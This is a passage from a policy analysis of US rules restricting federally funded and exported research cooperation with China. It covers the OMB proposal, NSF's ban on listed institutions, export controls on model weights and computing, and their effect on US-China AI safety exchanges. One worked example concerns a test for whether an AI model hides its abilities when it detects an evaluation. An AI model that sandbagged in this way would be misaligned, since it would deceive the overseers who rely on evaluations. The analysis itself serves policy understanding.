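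Nobody can reasonably quantify the effect of the prosecutions alone, because the China Initiative began less than three months after the NIH letter, and a professor worried about a mistake on a grant form had reason to fear both. The best evidence that prosecutions mattered is what scientists said, especially the 84 percent of those avoiding grants who cited legal liability. These respondents were the people most inclined to blame the government, but they named a specific legal risk, not just a bad atmosphere.

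### What the studies leave out

All four statistical studies measure losses to science, but none estimates how many secrets the investigations protected, so they cannot show whether the policy did more good than harm. They count a cancelled project as a loss even if it would have given the Chinese military something useful.

In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued that the Initiative had little benefit to offset its harm, writing that it had turned up "very little, if any evidence" of trade secrets passing to China. That is fair for the disclosure cases but too sweeping for the whole programme, which included convictions for stealing trade secrets. It also leaves out any thefts that the programme deterred.

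In the Committee of 100's survey, nearly three-quarters of scientists not of Chinese descent wanted the government to be tougher on China over intellectual property theft, according to Times Higher Education's *Ethnic Chinese scientists fear heavy US surveillance*. That was nearly twice the share among scientists of Chinese descent.

Flynn and colleagues accept that the damage they found has to be weighed against security. They suggest studying narrower fields, because collaboration is much riskier in some than in others. The current estimates of lost citations and funding are averages across fields as different as cell biology and semiconductor engineering.

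## Could the NASA ban be extended to all federally funded research?

The White House has already tried to extend the ban. On May 29, 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rule that would stop researchers from using federal grants to work with Chinese state institutions, even in projects with many other countries. Congress has blocked the rule through December 11. The National Science Foundation has announced a narrower ban that covers only institutions on US restricted lists, and a bill in the House would apply a similar ban to every agency. As of December 5, OMB's rule was still a proposal and the bill had not become law.

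### What OMB proposed

The ban is section 200.220 of OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), a rewrite of the common rules for federal grants. Grant recipients, and anyone they pass the money on to, could not spend grant money on any "collaboration" or "activity" that involved a covered foreign country or entity, even if other countries also took part.

The ban would apply to research costs, technical assistance, travel and indirect costs. Indirect costs are the part of a grant that pays for a university's buildings, electricity and administration. OMB says recipients may still collaborate using non-federal money, but a university would have to make sure that no federal money for indirect costs supported the work.

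The proposal covers any country that federal law designates as a foreign adversary, as a "country of particular concern", or as subject to sanctions or restrictions relating to national security, defence or intelligence. It does not list these countries, but China would be covered because it is already a designated foreign adversary. The last category is the vaguest. Cole Donovan, a former OSTP and State Department official now at the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, warned that it could include allies, because the Biden administration had placed semiconductor export restrictions on 17 European Union countries (Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*). OMB probably does not intend to cover allies, but the wording allows it.

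An organisation would be a covered entity if it met any one of three conditions:

- A covered country owns or controls it, or it acts on that country's behalf.
- A federal agency has named it an "entity of particular concern" on a list required by law.
- It is affiliated with a covered country's military, intelligence or security services.

China's public universities belong to the state, so most Chinese academics would work for a covered entity even if their university did no military research. The proposal would not automatically cover privately owned Chinese companies. On this point it is narrower than NASA's reading of the Wolf Amendment, which includes every company incorporated in China.

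OMB did not define "collaboration" or "activity". NASA has had to issue guidance on what its own restriction allows. Under OMB's rule, researchers would need similar guidance from dozens of agencies, which might interpret the rule differently.

An agency could allow an exception only if a federal statute expressly authorised the activity, or if the agency's head or a designee found that the activity posed no risk to national security and was in the national interest.

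### How it compares with the Wolf Amendment

OMB cited the Wolf Amendment as the leading precedent for its proposal. The law firm Schwabe's *New Grant Regulations from OMB* describes the proposal as extending Wolf-type restrictions across the government, but Zhang, who covers science policy for the American Institute of Physics, sees little similarity beyond the general idea of restricting international work.

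| | Wolf Amendment | OMB's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Condition that Congress renews each year | Regulation with no expiry date |
| Money covered | All of NASA's and OSTP's spending under the annual act, including staff time | Grants and similar awards from every agency, but not the agencies' own spending |
| Foreign parties | China and Chinese-owned companies | Several countries, their state institutions and certain other organisations |
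| Work that includes a third country | Generally allowed | Not allowed without an exception |
| Who grants exceptions | NASA or OSTP, after consulting the FBI | The agency's head or a designee |
| Notice to Congress | At least 30 days before the activity | None required |

OMB's proposal is weaker than the Wolf Amendment in that it would restrict a university spending a Commerce Department grant but not the department's own scientists, who could still run joint tests with a Chinese laboratory on their government salaries. Exceptions would also require less paperwork, but the proposed security test is nearly as strict as NASA's, and the official granting one would also have to show that the work served the national interest.

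The biggest change is the ban on multilateral work. It would prevent researchers from getting round the restriction by adding a token partner from a third country, but it would also stop projects in which the other countries do most of the work.

### A ten-country AI project

Suppose an American computer scientist has an NSF grant to study how to test AI models for dangerous abilities. She belongs to a project in which one university from each of ten countries runs the same tests on freely available models and publishes the results. The Chinese member is a state university in Shanghai that is not on any US restricted list.

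The Wolf Amendment does not affect her, because it does not cover NSF. Even if NASA funded her, she could take part because the project is multilateral.

Under OMB's rule, the Shanghai university would be a covered entity because the Chinese state owns it. The scientist could not use her grant to pay for her own time on the project, for a student to run the tests, for computing or for a flight to a project meeting in Singapore. These limits would apply even though she worked mainly with the British team and anyone could read the results.

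She could ask NSF for an exception, but an official might hesitate to certify that research on dangerous AI abilities posed no risk to national security. A private foundation could pay for her share instead, if it also covered the overheads and her grant-funded students and equipment stayed out of the project. Her partners could expel the Shanghai university, but Stand Up for Science considers it unreasonable to expect foreign partners to do this for Americans' sake. If none of this worked, she would have to leave, and the other nine countries, including China, could decide without her how to test the models.

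Much larger projects could have the same problem. Zhang reports that the rule could end grants to Americans working on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Donovan says that money Congress appropriates directly for ITER, a multinational fusion reactor, would be safe, but grants for related work at other foreign reactors would not.

### The case for the rule

OMB's main argument is consistency. A Chinese university that cannot work with a NASA-funded engineer may be able to do the same research with that engineer's NSF-funded colleague. OMB argues that a single standard would reduce the risk for all agencies, and that Congress has already recognised the risk for some of them. OMB included indirect costs so that universities could not use their accounting to avoid the ban.

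The comparison with NASA's restriction also weakens OMB's case, because Congress has renewed the Wolf Amendment for 15 years and could have added NSF or NIH to it in any of those years. In its explanation of section 200.220, OMB gave no example of a grant-funded collaboration that harmed national security. According to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, OMB also conceded that it could not quantify the overall rule's cost.

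A stronger argument for a broad ban is that lists of dangerous institutions are always incomplete. An unlisted university may still work for the Chinese military, and an American professor would struggle to find out. This is a reason to check unlisted partners, but OMB's rule would also stop work with those that passed the check.

### The objections

The proposal drew nearly 500,000 comments, but it also covered diversity programmes, gender and the government's power to cancel grants, so the total does not measure opposition to section 200.220. More than 300 organisations had asked OMB for six more weeks to comment.

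Donovan predicted that universities would limit their foreign work and seek exceptions only when they had to. NASA has certified few exceptions, which supports his prediction. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) reported warnings from academics that the rule could bring American and Chinese science close to a "near-complete decoupling". That description is fair for federally funded work because most Chinese research universities are state institutions, although China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in making the rule look extreme.

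Senate Democrats asked OMB on July 1 to withdraw the whole rule, arguing that it exceeded the office's legal authority, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*. OMB relies mainly on a statute that lets it set "financial management policies and requirements" for federal agencies. Deciding which countries American scientists may work with looks more like foreign policy than financial management. OMB could reply that it would only be deciding what federal money pays for. The section might also be too vague. In defending another part of the rule, OMB cited a Supreme Court decision requiring grant conditions to be unambiguous. A definition that leaves universities unsure how it applies to European allies may not meet that standard.

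Stand Up for Science also argues that, under the rule, grant-funded research could lose the fundamental research exclusion, the exemption from export controls for work that scientists intend to publish. It says restrictions on international collaboration would "disqualify" federally funded projects. If so, a laboratory might need a licence to share results with a partner in a country that the ban did not cover.

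Loss of the exemption would be the rule's broadest effect, but it is far from certain. Section 200.220 restricts whom researchers may work with, not what they may publish. NASA's grantees have worked under a similar condition since 2012, and there is no sign that they have lost the exemption because of it. The government could remove most of the doubt by stating in the final rule that the exemption still applies.

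### How Congress blocked it

OMB wanted the rule to take effect by October 1. On August 2, Senate appropriators from both parties announced a stopgap spending bill that would block it, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 on August 8, and the House passed it 370 to 48 on September 1, according to APPA, which represents public power utilities. President Trump signed it the next day.

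Section 157, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), bars the government from issuing or finalising the rule, or a "substantially similar rule", through December 11. It took effect as soon as the president signed the law, so OMB could not issue the rule in the last weeks of September.

The large majorities voted for a bill to keep the government open, which included the block. The block also doesn't show that Congress opposes a ban on research with China. AIBS mainly objected that the rule would let political appointees overrule expert reviewers and let agencies cancel grants when their priorities changed. A Republican could oppose the rule for weakening congressional control over spending and still support section 200.220.

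As of December 5, the block had six days left. *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, an appeal to contact lawmakers, warned that none of the proposed funding bills would extend it. Another stopgap might not extend it automatically either. Several other provisions of the current law last until the law's general expiry date, so Congress can prolong them by changing that date. But section 157 has its own deadline, December 11, so Congress would probably have to change that deadline separately.

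If the block lapses, OMB can issue a final rule on or after December 12, although universities or other grant recipients could still challenge it in court. AIBS reported in late November that several agencies were adopting parts of the proposal on their own, and it asked Congress to make clear that the block applied to them too. Some NIH grantees have reportedly been told to get approval before publishing with any co-author from a foreign institution, even if all the research took place in the United States.

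### NSF's ban on listed institutions

NSF announced its own ban on July 8 in a letter to researchers, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. It had previously weighed the risks and benefits of each collaboration separately, according to Quaggin's *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (2026). It now plans to rule out institutions on any of 12 government lists, a count from Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*.

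Researchers could not use NSF money to work with a listed institution or any of its employees. During an NSF award, its senior researchers also could not hold a post at a listed institution or accept research funding from one. This second restriction would apply even if the outside post were unrelated to the NSF project.

Both the university and its senior researchers would have to certify that they complied. The law firm Steptoe warns in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) that a false certification could lead to civil claims, even if the university was reckless rather than dishonest. NSF did not define "collaboration", so Steptoe advises universities to check joint papers, visiting scholars, shared data and projects with many partners. It also recommends that a central office review grant applications instead of leaving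 the review to professors.

Opinions differ on how much Chinese science the ban would cover. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* quotes a passage from the journal Science that describes it as covering nearly all Chinese research institutions. But 凤凰网's *多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规* (mid-July 2026) found that Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang universities were not on the US Commerce Department's Entity List as whole institutions, while Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University had been on it since 2001. Organisations on the list need a licence to receive items subject to US export controls.

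That survey soon went out of date. China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) reported on August 1 that the Pentagon had added some of China's most prominent universities to its research security list, one of the 12. When another agency adds a university to its list, an NSF-funded project that was lawful when it began could become forbidden without a new decision by NSF.

In *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (胡, 2026), published in a Chinese state newspaper, Hu Dingkun objected that NSF was using the lists for a purpose they were not made for. One Pentagon list, for example, keeps Chinese companies out of the American military's supply chain, while a communications list covers equipment and services sold in the United States. Neither forbids joint research. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) also tells its researchers that the lists have different legal purposes,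 but adds that funders may use them to set further restrictions. Hu's objection is therefore weak as a legal argument, but stronger as a criticism of the policy, because a company that makes insecure cameras is not necessarily a dangerous partner for published research in mathematics.

NSF's letter gave the starting date only as fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1. According to AIBS, NSF has since removed from its draft grant guidance the provisions that depended solely on OMB's proposal. That change would not necessarily affect the ban on listed institutions, because the ban came from NSF's own letter. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reported on December 4 that NSF still faced calls to revise its security policies. It is unclear whether NSF has begun to apply the ban.

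### Moolenaar's bill

Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the select committee on China, welcomed NSF's decision and called on all agencies to follow it. On May 19, he had introduced a bill that would require them to do so. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026) would forbid the use of federal research awards, including contracts, for work with an institution on any of 14 named lists or with a person associated with such an institution. The president or certain cabinet members could designate further lists. One of the named lists covers companies linked to forced labour in Xinjiang, so the bill is not only about military technology.

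Unlike OMB and NSF, Moolenaar defined collaboration. His definition includes joint projects, co-authored papers, shared data or software, visiting scholars and joint supervision of students, as long as they are part of the federally funded work. A professor with a federal grant could still use private money to write a separate paper with a listed university. Zhang's description of the bill, as blocking all work with listed institutions while a researcher holds a federal grant, is broader than the text.

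An agency head could waive the ban if doing so was necessary to advance national security, or if the collaboration was essential for a clearly defined scientific, public health or security purpose. The agency would have to notify Congress within 30 days after granting the waiver, whereas NASA must do so before the activity. The scientific waiver is more realistic than a "no risk" test, because an official can admit that a project carries some risk and still approve it.

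The bill went to the House science committee, and the Senate has a bill with the same title. If Congress passes neither before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to introduce them again.

### What each design would do to open research

The table applies the four designs to a project that breaks no other law and publishes all its results. NASA funds the American side in the first column of rules, and an NSF grant funds it in the others.

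| Chinese partner | Wolf Amendment | OMB's rule | NSF's ban | Moolenaar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted state university, no third country | Needs certification | Needs an exception | Allowed | Allowed |
| Unlisted state university, ten-country project | Allowed | Needs an exception | Allowed | Allowed |
| Listed university, ten-country project | Allowed | Needs an exception | Probably forbidden | Needs a waiver |
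| Unlisted private company, no third country | Needs certification | Allowed if it has no state or military ties | Allowed | Allowed |

The ten-country AI project could therefore continue under NSF's ban and Moolenaar's bill, but only until an agency listed the Shanghai university. Researchers can check whether a partner is on a list more easily than they can judge whether a foreign government controls that partner. In a large project, they would have to keep checking because partners join and scientists change jobs.

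Lists also let the government restrict the institutions that worry it most without stopping all joint research. That advantage shrinks as the lists grow. If the Pentagon and other agencies listed every major Chinese research university, NSF's ban would have much the same effect on university research as OMB's rule, and Congress's block on OMB would do little to prevent that.

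## Which laws apply to an AI safety exchange with Chinese researchers?

Funding conditions such as the Wolf Amendment apply only when federal money pays for an exchange. Export controls and trade-secret law apply no matter who pays, and what they restrict depends mainly on what the Americans tell or give the Chinese side. An American who discusses published research faces little legal risk under either. The risk is higher for sharing unpublished material and highest for sharing an unreleased model.

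### The official dialogue and the expert talks

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI safety after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, but announced few details. Officials in both countries had grown more worried since April, when the American company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks.

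Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued at an Asia Society event in San Francisco that such talks serve American security, Chow reported. They show Americans what China is building, where it is failing and where it is vulnerable. Chinese participants can learn the same things about American AI, so export controls matter even in a friendly conversation about safety.

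The first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade talks, China's Commerce Ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's published wording. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese version called it AI and put the exchange "in November 2026".

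The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The published announcement of the dialogue and the channel does not mention export licences, and such an announcement cannot change export regulations or protect a participant from prosecution.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, which had spoken to people close to the negotiations, gave a fuller agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It suggested that the governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information,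 and what should happen if one side failed to report. EconoTimes noted in mid-November that public statements had not explained what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That report does not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the planned November round took place. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

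Private experts have also held Track 2 talks. 玉渊谭天 interviewed leading participants and mentioned several outside organisations that travel between the two countries. It also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought his state could start building trust with China while Washington moved more slowly. The Wolf Amendment does not cover state officials, but they would still have to follow federal export controls.

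The law matters more as these talks get closer to actual testing. In late November, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Officials could discuss such duties in general terms without revealing anything about a particular model, but comparing how two laboratories test their systems would require more detail.

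### When a conversation is an export

Export controls cover technical information as well as goods. An American can export information by emailing it to someone in China or explaining it to them on a video call. Telling it to a Chinese citizen in California can also count, because the law treats the release of controlled information to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Holding a workshop in San Francisco instead of Shanghai therefore does not avoid the controls.

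Two exclusions from export controls protect most academic exchange. Published information is not controlled, so an American may explain a public paper to anyone. The fundamental research exclusion generally covers research that scientists intend to publish, so a university team can discuss its results with Chinese colleagues before the paper comes out.

AI safety research fits the second exclusion less neatly than most science because safety researchers sometimes have good reasons not to publish. If test questions become public, developers may train their models on them, which makes the results unreliable. A detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack could help other attackers. Researchers who keep such material secret may lose the exclusion.

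Losing the exclusion does not make a conversation illegal, but the researcher then has to find out whether the information is controlled. The subject of a test may matter more than the fact that it tests AI. A method for checking whether a chatbot flatters its users is unlikely to contain anything sensitive, while one for checking whether a model can break into a power company's network may contain technical details that would be sensitive even if no AI were involved.

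### Model weights and rented computing power

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's help. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a category in the export regulations for certain model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left much of it in the regulations.

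On November 19, 2026, a new rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the category for model weights, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.

American developers no longer face an export control written specifically for model weights, but separate restrictions on particular recipients may still bar them from sending unpublished weights to some people or organizations in China. This question hardly arises for models that anyone can download. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at other points.

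The November rule tightened control over one of those points, access to computing power. Chinese companies can't freely buy the best American chips, but they have been able to rent them in data centres abroad. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters in China or an ultimate parent company that is Chinese.

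The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity, within one data centre or a group of linked ones. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, is rated at just under 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 of them. A joint safety test would usually need far fewer. But the threshold is an aggregate, so a data centre operator with many Chinese customers might have to count even a small job.

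Morrison Foerster describes the restriction in terms of companies. It is less clear how it would apply to a Chinese university or government laboratory.

The rule could also complicate tests in third countries. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying recipients headquartered in the United States. If American and Chinese researchers wanted a Singaporean institute to host a model on its own new server, so that neither side controlled the test, the American supplier would probably need a licence to ship the chips. Renting a server from an American company in Singapore might avoid the licence requirement.

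These details could change, because BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury helped write it, so Bessent's department shaped the new restrictions while he was leading the AI talks with China. Washington treats talking to China about AI safety and denying it computing power as compatible policies, so Americans should not take the official dialogue as a sign that enforcement will ease.

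### Zhipu and the Beijing Academy

In 2025 the Commerce Department added to its Entity List two Chinese organisations that had taken part in international AI safety work. Zhipu, an AI company, had signed the safety commitments developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, had hosted a dialogue on AI safety.

Nobody may send a listed organisation items subject to US export controls without a licence. In a safety exchange, those items could include unpublished software or technical information as well as chips. The restriction depends on who receives an item, so removing the category for model weights does not lift it. An American company that wanted to give Zhipu the weights of an unreleased model should assume it needs a licence.

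The listing does not forbid Americans to talk to Zhipu's staff, attend a conference at the Academy or explain a published paper there. It restricts only what the organisations may receive, so an American may read their safety research or accept their test results. Co-writing a paper is not in itself an export, but sharing unpublished material while working on it could be.

Other agencies can add consequences to a listing. The National Science Foundation's planned ban on work with flagged institutions would extend the export restriction to research funding. An American scientist might then be allowed to discuss a paper with a colleague at the Beijing Academy but not to use an NSF grant to write one together.

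The listings make it harder to hold Chinese developers to their safety promises. If Zhipu reports that it has met its Seoul commitments, American experts can read the report and ask questions. If they wanted to check the results by sending the company their own unpublished testing software, they would probably need a licence. Neither the Seoul commitments nor membership of a safety forum creates an exemption from export controls.

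The Commerce Department can add or remove names at any time, so organisers have to check the current list before each exchange. They also have to look up each participant's employer, since someone who attends as a private expert may work for a listed laboratory.

### Trade secrets after the Ding case

A judge upheld former Google engineer Linwei Ding's convictions for stealing AI trade secrets but overturned his convictions for economic espionage. Prosecutors can prove trade secret theft without connecting the secrets to a foreign state. For economic espionage, they must prove the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign state, and plans to do business in China may not be enough.

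An engineer who secretly gave an employer's files to a Chinese government laboratory would be in a worse position than Ding on this point, because the recipient's identity would be strong evidence that the engineer expected the government to benefit. A good motive might not help, since someone could believe that sharing a safety technique would prevent an accident and still know that the technique belonged to the company.

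Safety methods can be trade secrets too. A list of weaknesses found in an unreleased model probably qualifies if the company protects it, since a competitor could use it to improve its own product or attack the company's. General knowledge about how to test models does not qualify.

The company can remove most of this risk by agreeing to the exchange, because an employee who shares information with the owner's permission has not stolen it. The permission has to come from someone entitled to give it and should state what the employee may discuss. The company's permission does not replace an export licence, since the government may prohibit a company from sending its own information abroad.

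### Sanctions and disclosure

Financial sanctions can also forbid Americans to pay or provide services to particular people and organisations, though they do not apply to China as a whole. Paying for a sanctioned person's hotel is different from speaking at the same conference, so an organiser who covers expenses needs to check the names of the guests as well as their employers.

Researchers with federal grants also have to tell the funding agency about relevant foreign posts and support. A conversation is neither, but if a Chinese laboratory offers an American researcher a visiting title, pays for a student or provides free computing time, the researcher may have to disclose it. As in the China Initiative's disclosure cases, the legal danger would come from hiding that support rather than from the exchange itself.

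### One exchange in four versions

Suppose an American team has invented a test for whether an AI model hides its abilities when it detects signs of an evaluation. A researcher at a Chinese university wants to know how the test works. Neither the researcher nor the university is on a restricted list. The table shows what each kind of American would have to consider for four forms of contact.

| Exchange | Government scientist | Academic | Company employee | Non-profit researcher |
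|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk on published results | Agency approval; limits for NASA and OSTP | Generally free to speak | Employer's rules on public talks | Generally free to speak |
| Private talk about unpublished methods | Agency approval; secrecy rules; limits for NASA and OSTP | Export controls, unless an exclusion applies | Export controls and trade secrets | Export controls and any confidentiality agreement |
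| Joint test of an unreleased model | Developer's consent; export controls; certification for NASA and OSTP | Developer's consent; export controls | Employer's consent; export controls | Developer's consent; export controls |
| Co-authored paper on a federal grant | Agency's own rules; limits for NASA and OSTP | Grant conditions and disclosure | Same as the academic, if the grant pays for the work | Same as the academic, if the grant pays for the work |

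The law is clearest for a talk on published results. Export controls do not cover those results, and the audience can include people from Zhipu or the Beijing Academy. The speaker should keep to the published work when answering questions, because mentioning an unpublished detail after a public talk does not by itself make it public.

Scientists at the Commerce Department, NASA or OSTP need their agency's agreement to give the talk, and those at NASA or OSTP must also comply with the Wolf Amendment. Company employees need whatever approval their employer normally requires. The law usually doesn't require academics or non-profit researchers to get approval.

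**A private discussion of unpublished methods.** If the academic is writing a paper about the test and intends to publish the whole method, the fundamental research exclusion should cover the discussion. If the paper will describe the method but leave out the questions, the exclusion clearly covers the parts the academic will publish but may not cover the questions. The academic should therefore either leave the questions out of the conversation or first find out whether they are controlled.

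The company employee may be unable to use the exclusion if the employer has no plan to publish. Even information that isn't controlled may be the employer's trade secret. The non-profit researcher can have the same problem, because companies sometimes give outside testers early access to a model on condition that they keep the details confidential. A tester who passed those details on could break the contract and perhaps trade secret law.

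An agency's approval makes the conversation part of a government scientist's job, but does not by itself allow the scientist to release classified information or secrets that a company has given the agency. The Wolf Amendment would also apply to a NASA or OSTP scientist who discussed a joint project.

When a team jointly tests an unreleased model, how it arranges the test matters more than who its members are. In the most cautious arrangement, the Chinese researcher sends questions, and the American developer runs them on its own computers and returns only the scores. The developer can read everything before sending it. Even then, a detailed explanation of a low score may reveal more than the score.

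The developer could instead let the Chinese researcher question the model over the internet. The weights would stay in the United States, but the researcher would see the model's full answers. It is unclear when the developer would be exporting technical information by sharing those answers. The risk of an export is clearer if the test asks the model to write working attack software than if it asks about a made-up office dispute.

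Sending the weights to China is the riskiest arrangement. The specific control on weights is gone, but the developer would still have to check the recipient, the intended use and any other control that might apply. It also could no longer, in practice, stop the Chinese side from copying the model. Academics, non-profit researchers and officials need the developer's agreement for any of these arrangements, because the developer owns the model. NASA and OSTP staff would also need certification, even if the Justice Department's broad view of presidential diplomacy protected the talks that led to the test.

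The two teams would avoid most of these problems by using a model that anyone could already download. They could compare results without transferring weights or revealing a company's secrets. They would learn whether their methods agree, but not whether an unreleased model is safe.

For a co-authored paper on a federal grant, the source of the money matters more than the content, because the authors intend to publish the results. With a NASA grant, the academic would generally need a co-author from a third country. With an NSF grant, the announced ban on listed institutions, if in force, would cover the university in this example only if an agency listed it. OMB's broader proposal would cover the university if the Chinese state owned it, but Congress has blocked that rule for now.

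The academic would also have to disclose any reportable support from the Chinese side. A non-profit researcher or company employee paid from the same grant would have to follow its conditions. If their work were entirely privately funded, the grant conditions would not apply, but export controls still would. OMB's proposal does not cover a government scientist paid directly by an agency, but that scientist needs the agency's permission to take part.

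### Has anyone faced charges over AI safety work?

None of the well-known prosecutions concerns an exchange on AI safety, though a less publicised case may exist. No main accusation on APA Justice's list of scientists concerns one either, but that list dates from 2022, before most of the present contacts began. Later AI prosecutions have concerned stolen company secrets or the alleged diversion of servers to China.

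Di Jin was indicted in December 2026, and prosecutors accuse her of using a Beijing think tank as cover. Her case comes closest to the setting of a Track 2 dialogue, but the charges concern her conduct, not that of the Americans she met.

Without a prosecution, no court has had reason to decide how these laws apply to the harder versions of the example. Lawyers can advise confidently on a talk about a published paper, but for a partly published test method or remote access to an unreleased model, they have to predict how officials and judges would read rules written mostly for other technologies.

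## What do the precedents imply for AI safety exchanges, and what would lower the risk?

The precedents suggest that American academics will give up some lawful AI safety work with Chinese colleagues. Joint research on federal grants and work by researchers born in China are the most exposed. The precedents are a weaker guide to organised talks between experts, which have carried on despite the legal risks. Nobody has measured the loss in AI safety itself. Researchers could lower the risk by publishing their work before sharing it, and agencies could lower it by issuing clear written guidance, but neither step makes it much easier to share tests that have to stay secret.

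### The argument from precedent

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When rules are vague and penalties severe, people avoid contact that the law allows.
2. AI is a sensitive field, and many AI researchers in the United States come from China.
3. AI safety exchanges will therefore shrink even where they are legal.

The NASA and university cases partly support the first premise. Staff at NASA's Ames centre turned away astronomers whom the law allowed in, and many scientists said in surveys that they avoided federal grants for fear of making a mistake on a form. But both cases involve federal agencies or federal money, and many AI safety researchers work for companies or private non-profits.

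Technical standards, the shared specifications that let different companies' products work together, offer a closer parallel. In May 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company that took part in international standards bodies, to its Entity List. Within a week BIS, the department's export control office, issued a temporary licence for work on 5G standards. In 2020 it issued a longer-lasting exemption, which also covered only Huawei and its affiliates.

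Other listed organisations belonged to the same bodies, and American companies "stopped sharing information and data" there, as BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register (2024). Standards bodies began to regard the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. One organisation told BIS that, unless the exemption became broader, it expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting a listed party might attend.

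The organisations that complained wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to exaggerate, and some of the information they held back may have needed a licence. But BIS agreed with the organisations, even though it had little to gain from admitting that its own controls did harm. It blamed uncertainty about what the rules covered and did not mention fear of punishment, so vague rules may be enough to cause avoidance without severe penalties.

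The US government already treats some AI models as sensitive. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards. Three days later the government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. People planning an exchange around Fable 5 would have lost access to the model within days of its release, even if a lawyer had approved their plan.

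The rest of the second premise is less certain for AI safety than for AI in general. Engineers and computer scientists were among the most fearful groups in the 2022 survey of Chinese-origin researchers. No published count seems to cover AI safety, which is a much smaller field than AI as a whole and may employ fewer people from China.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing offsets the fear.

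### What might offset the fear

Privately funded work is not subject to the Wolf Amendment or other federal grant conditions, which account for much of the risk to academics. Export controls still apply. Private funding also can't fully separate a professor's private work from their federally funded laboratory, because they still have to disclose relevant Chinese support when applying for a federal grant.

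The history of the standards rules suggests that companies can be needlessly cautious even when they have lawyers who can tell them what is legal and apply for licences. A lawyer may be blamed for approving a risky meeting that goes wrong, but is unlikely to be blamed for one the company skipped. AI companies also have less reason to attend safety meetings than makers of phone equipment have to attend standards meetings, since the equipment makers lose sales if a rival writes the standard.

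The talks have more official support in 2026 than in most earlier years. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that President Trump had personally directed the dialogue. A prosecutor would find it awkward to treat a conversation about AI accidents as suspicious while the Treasury was holding the same one. But the support is for talks between officials, and it is inconsistent. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the first session took place while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI. Official support also did little for scientists in the past, since the United States had a science agreement with China throughout the China Initiative.

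No well-known charge has involved AI safety work, which is mildly reassuring. It would be more reassuring if prosecutors had had many exchanges of unpublished material to examine. Life scientists became more cautious even at universities where the press had reported no investigation, so fear can spread without a local case.

### Co-authorship and participants' accounts

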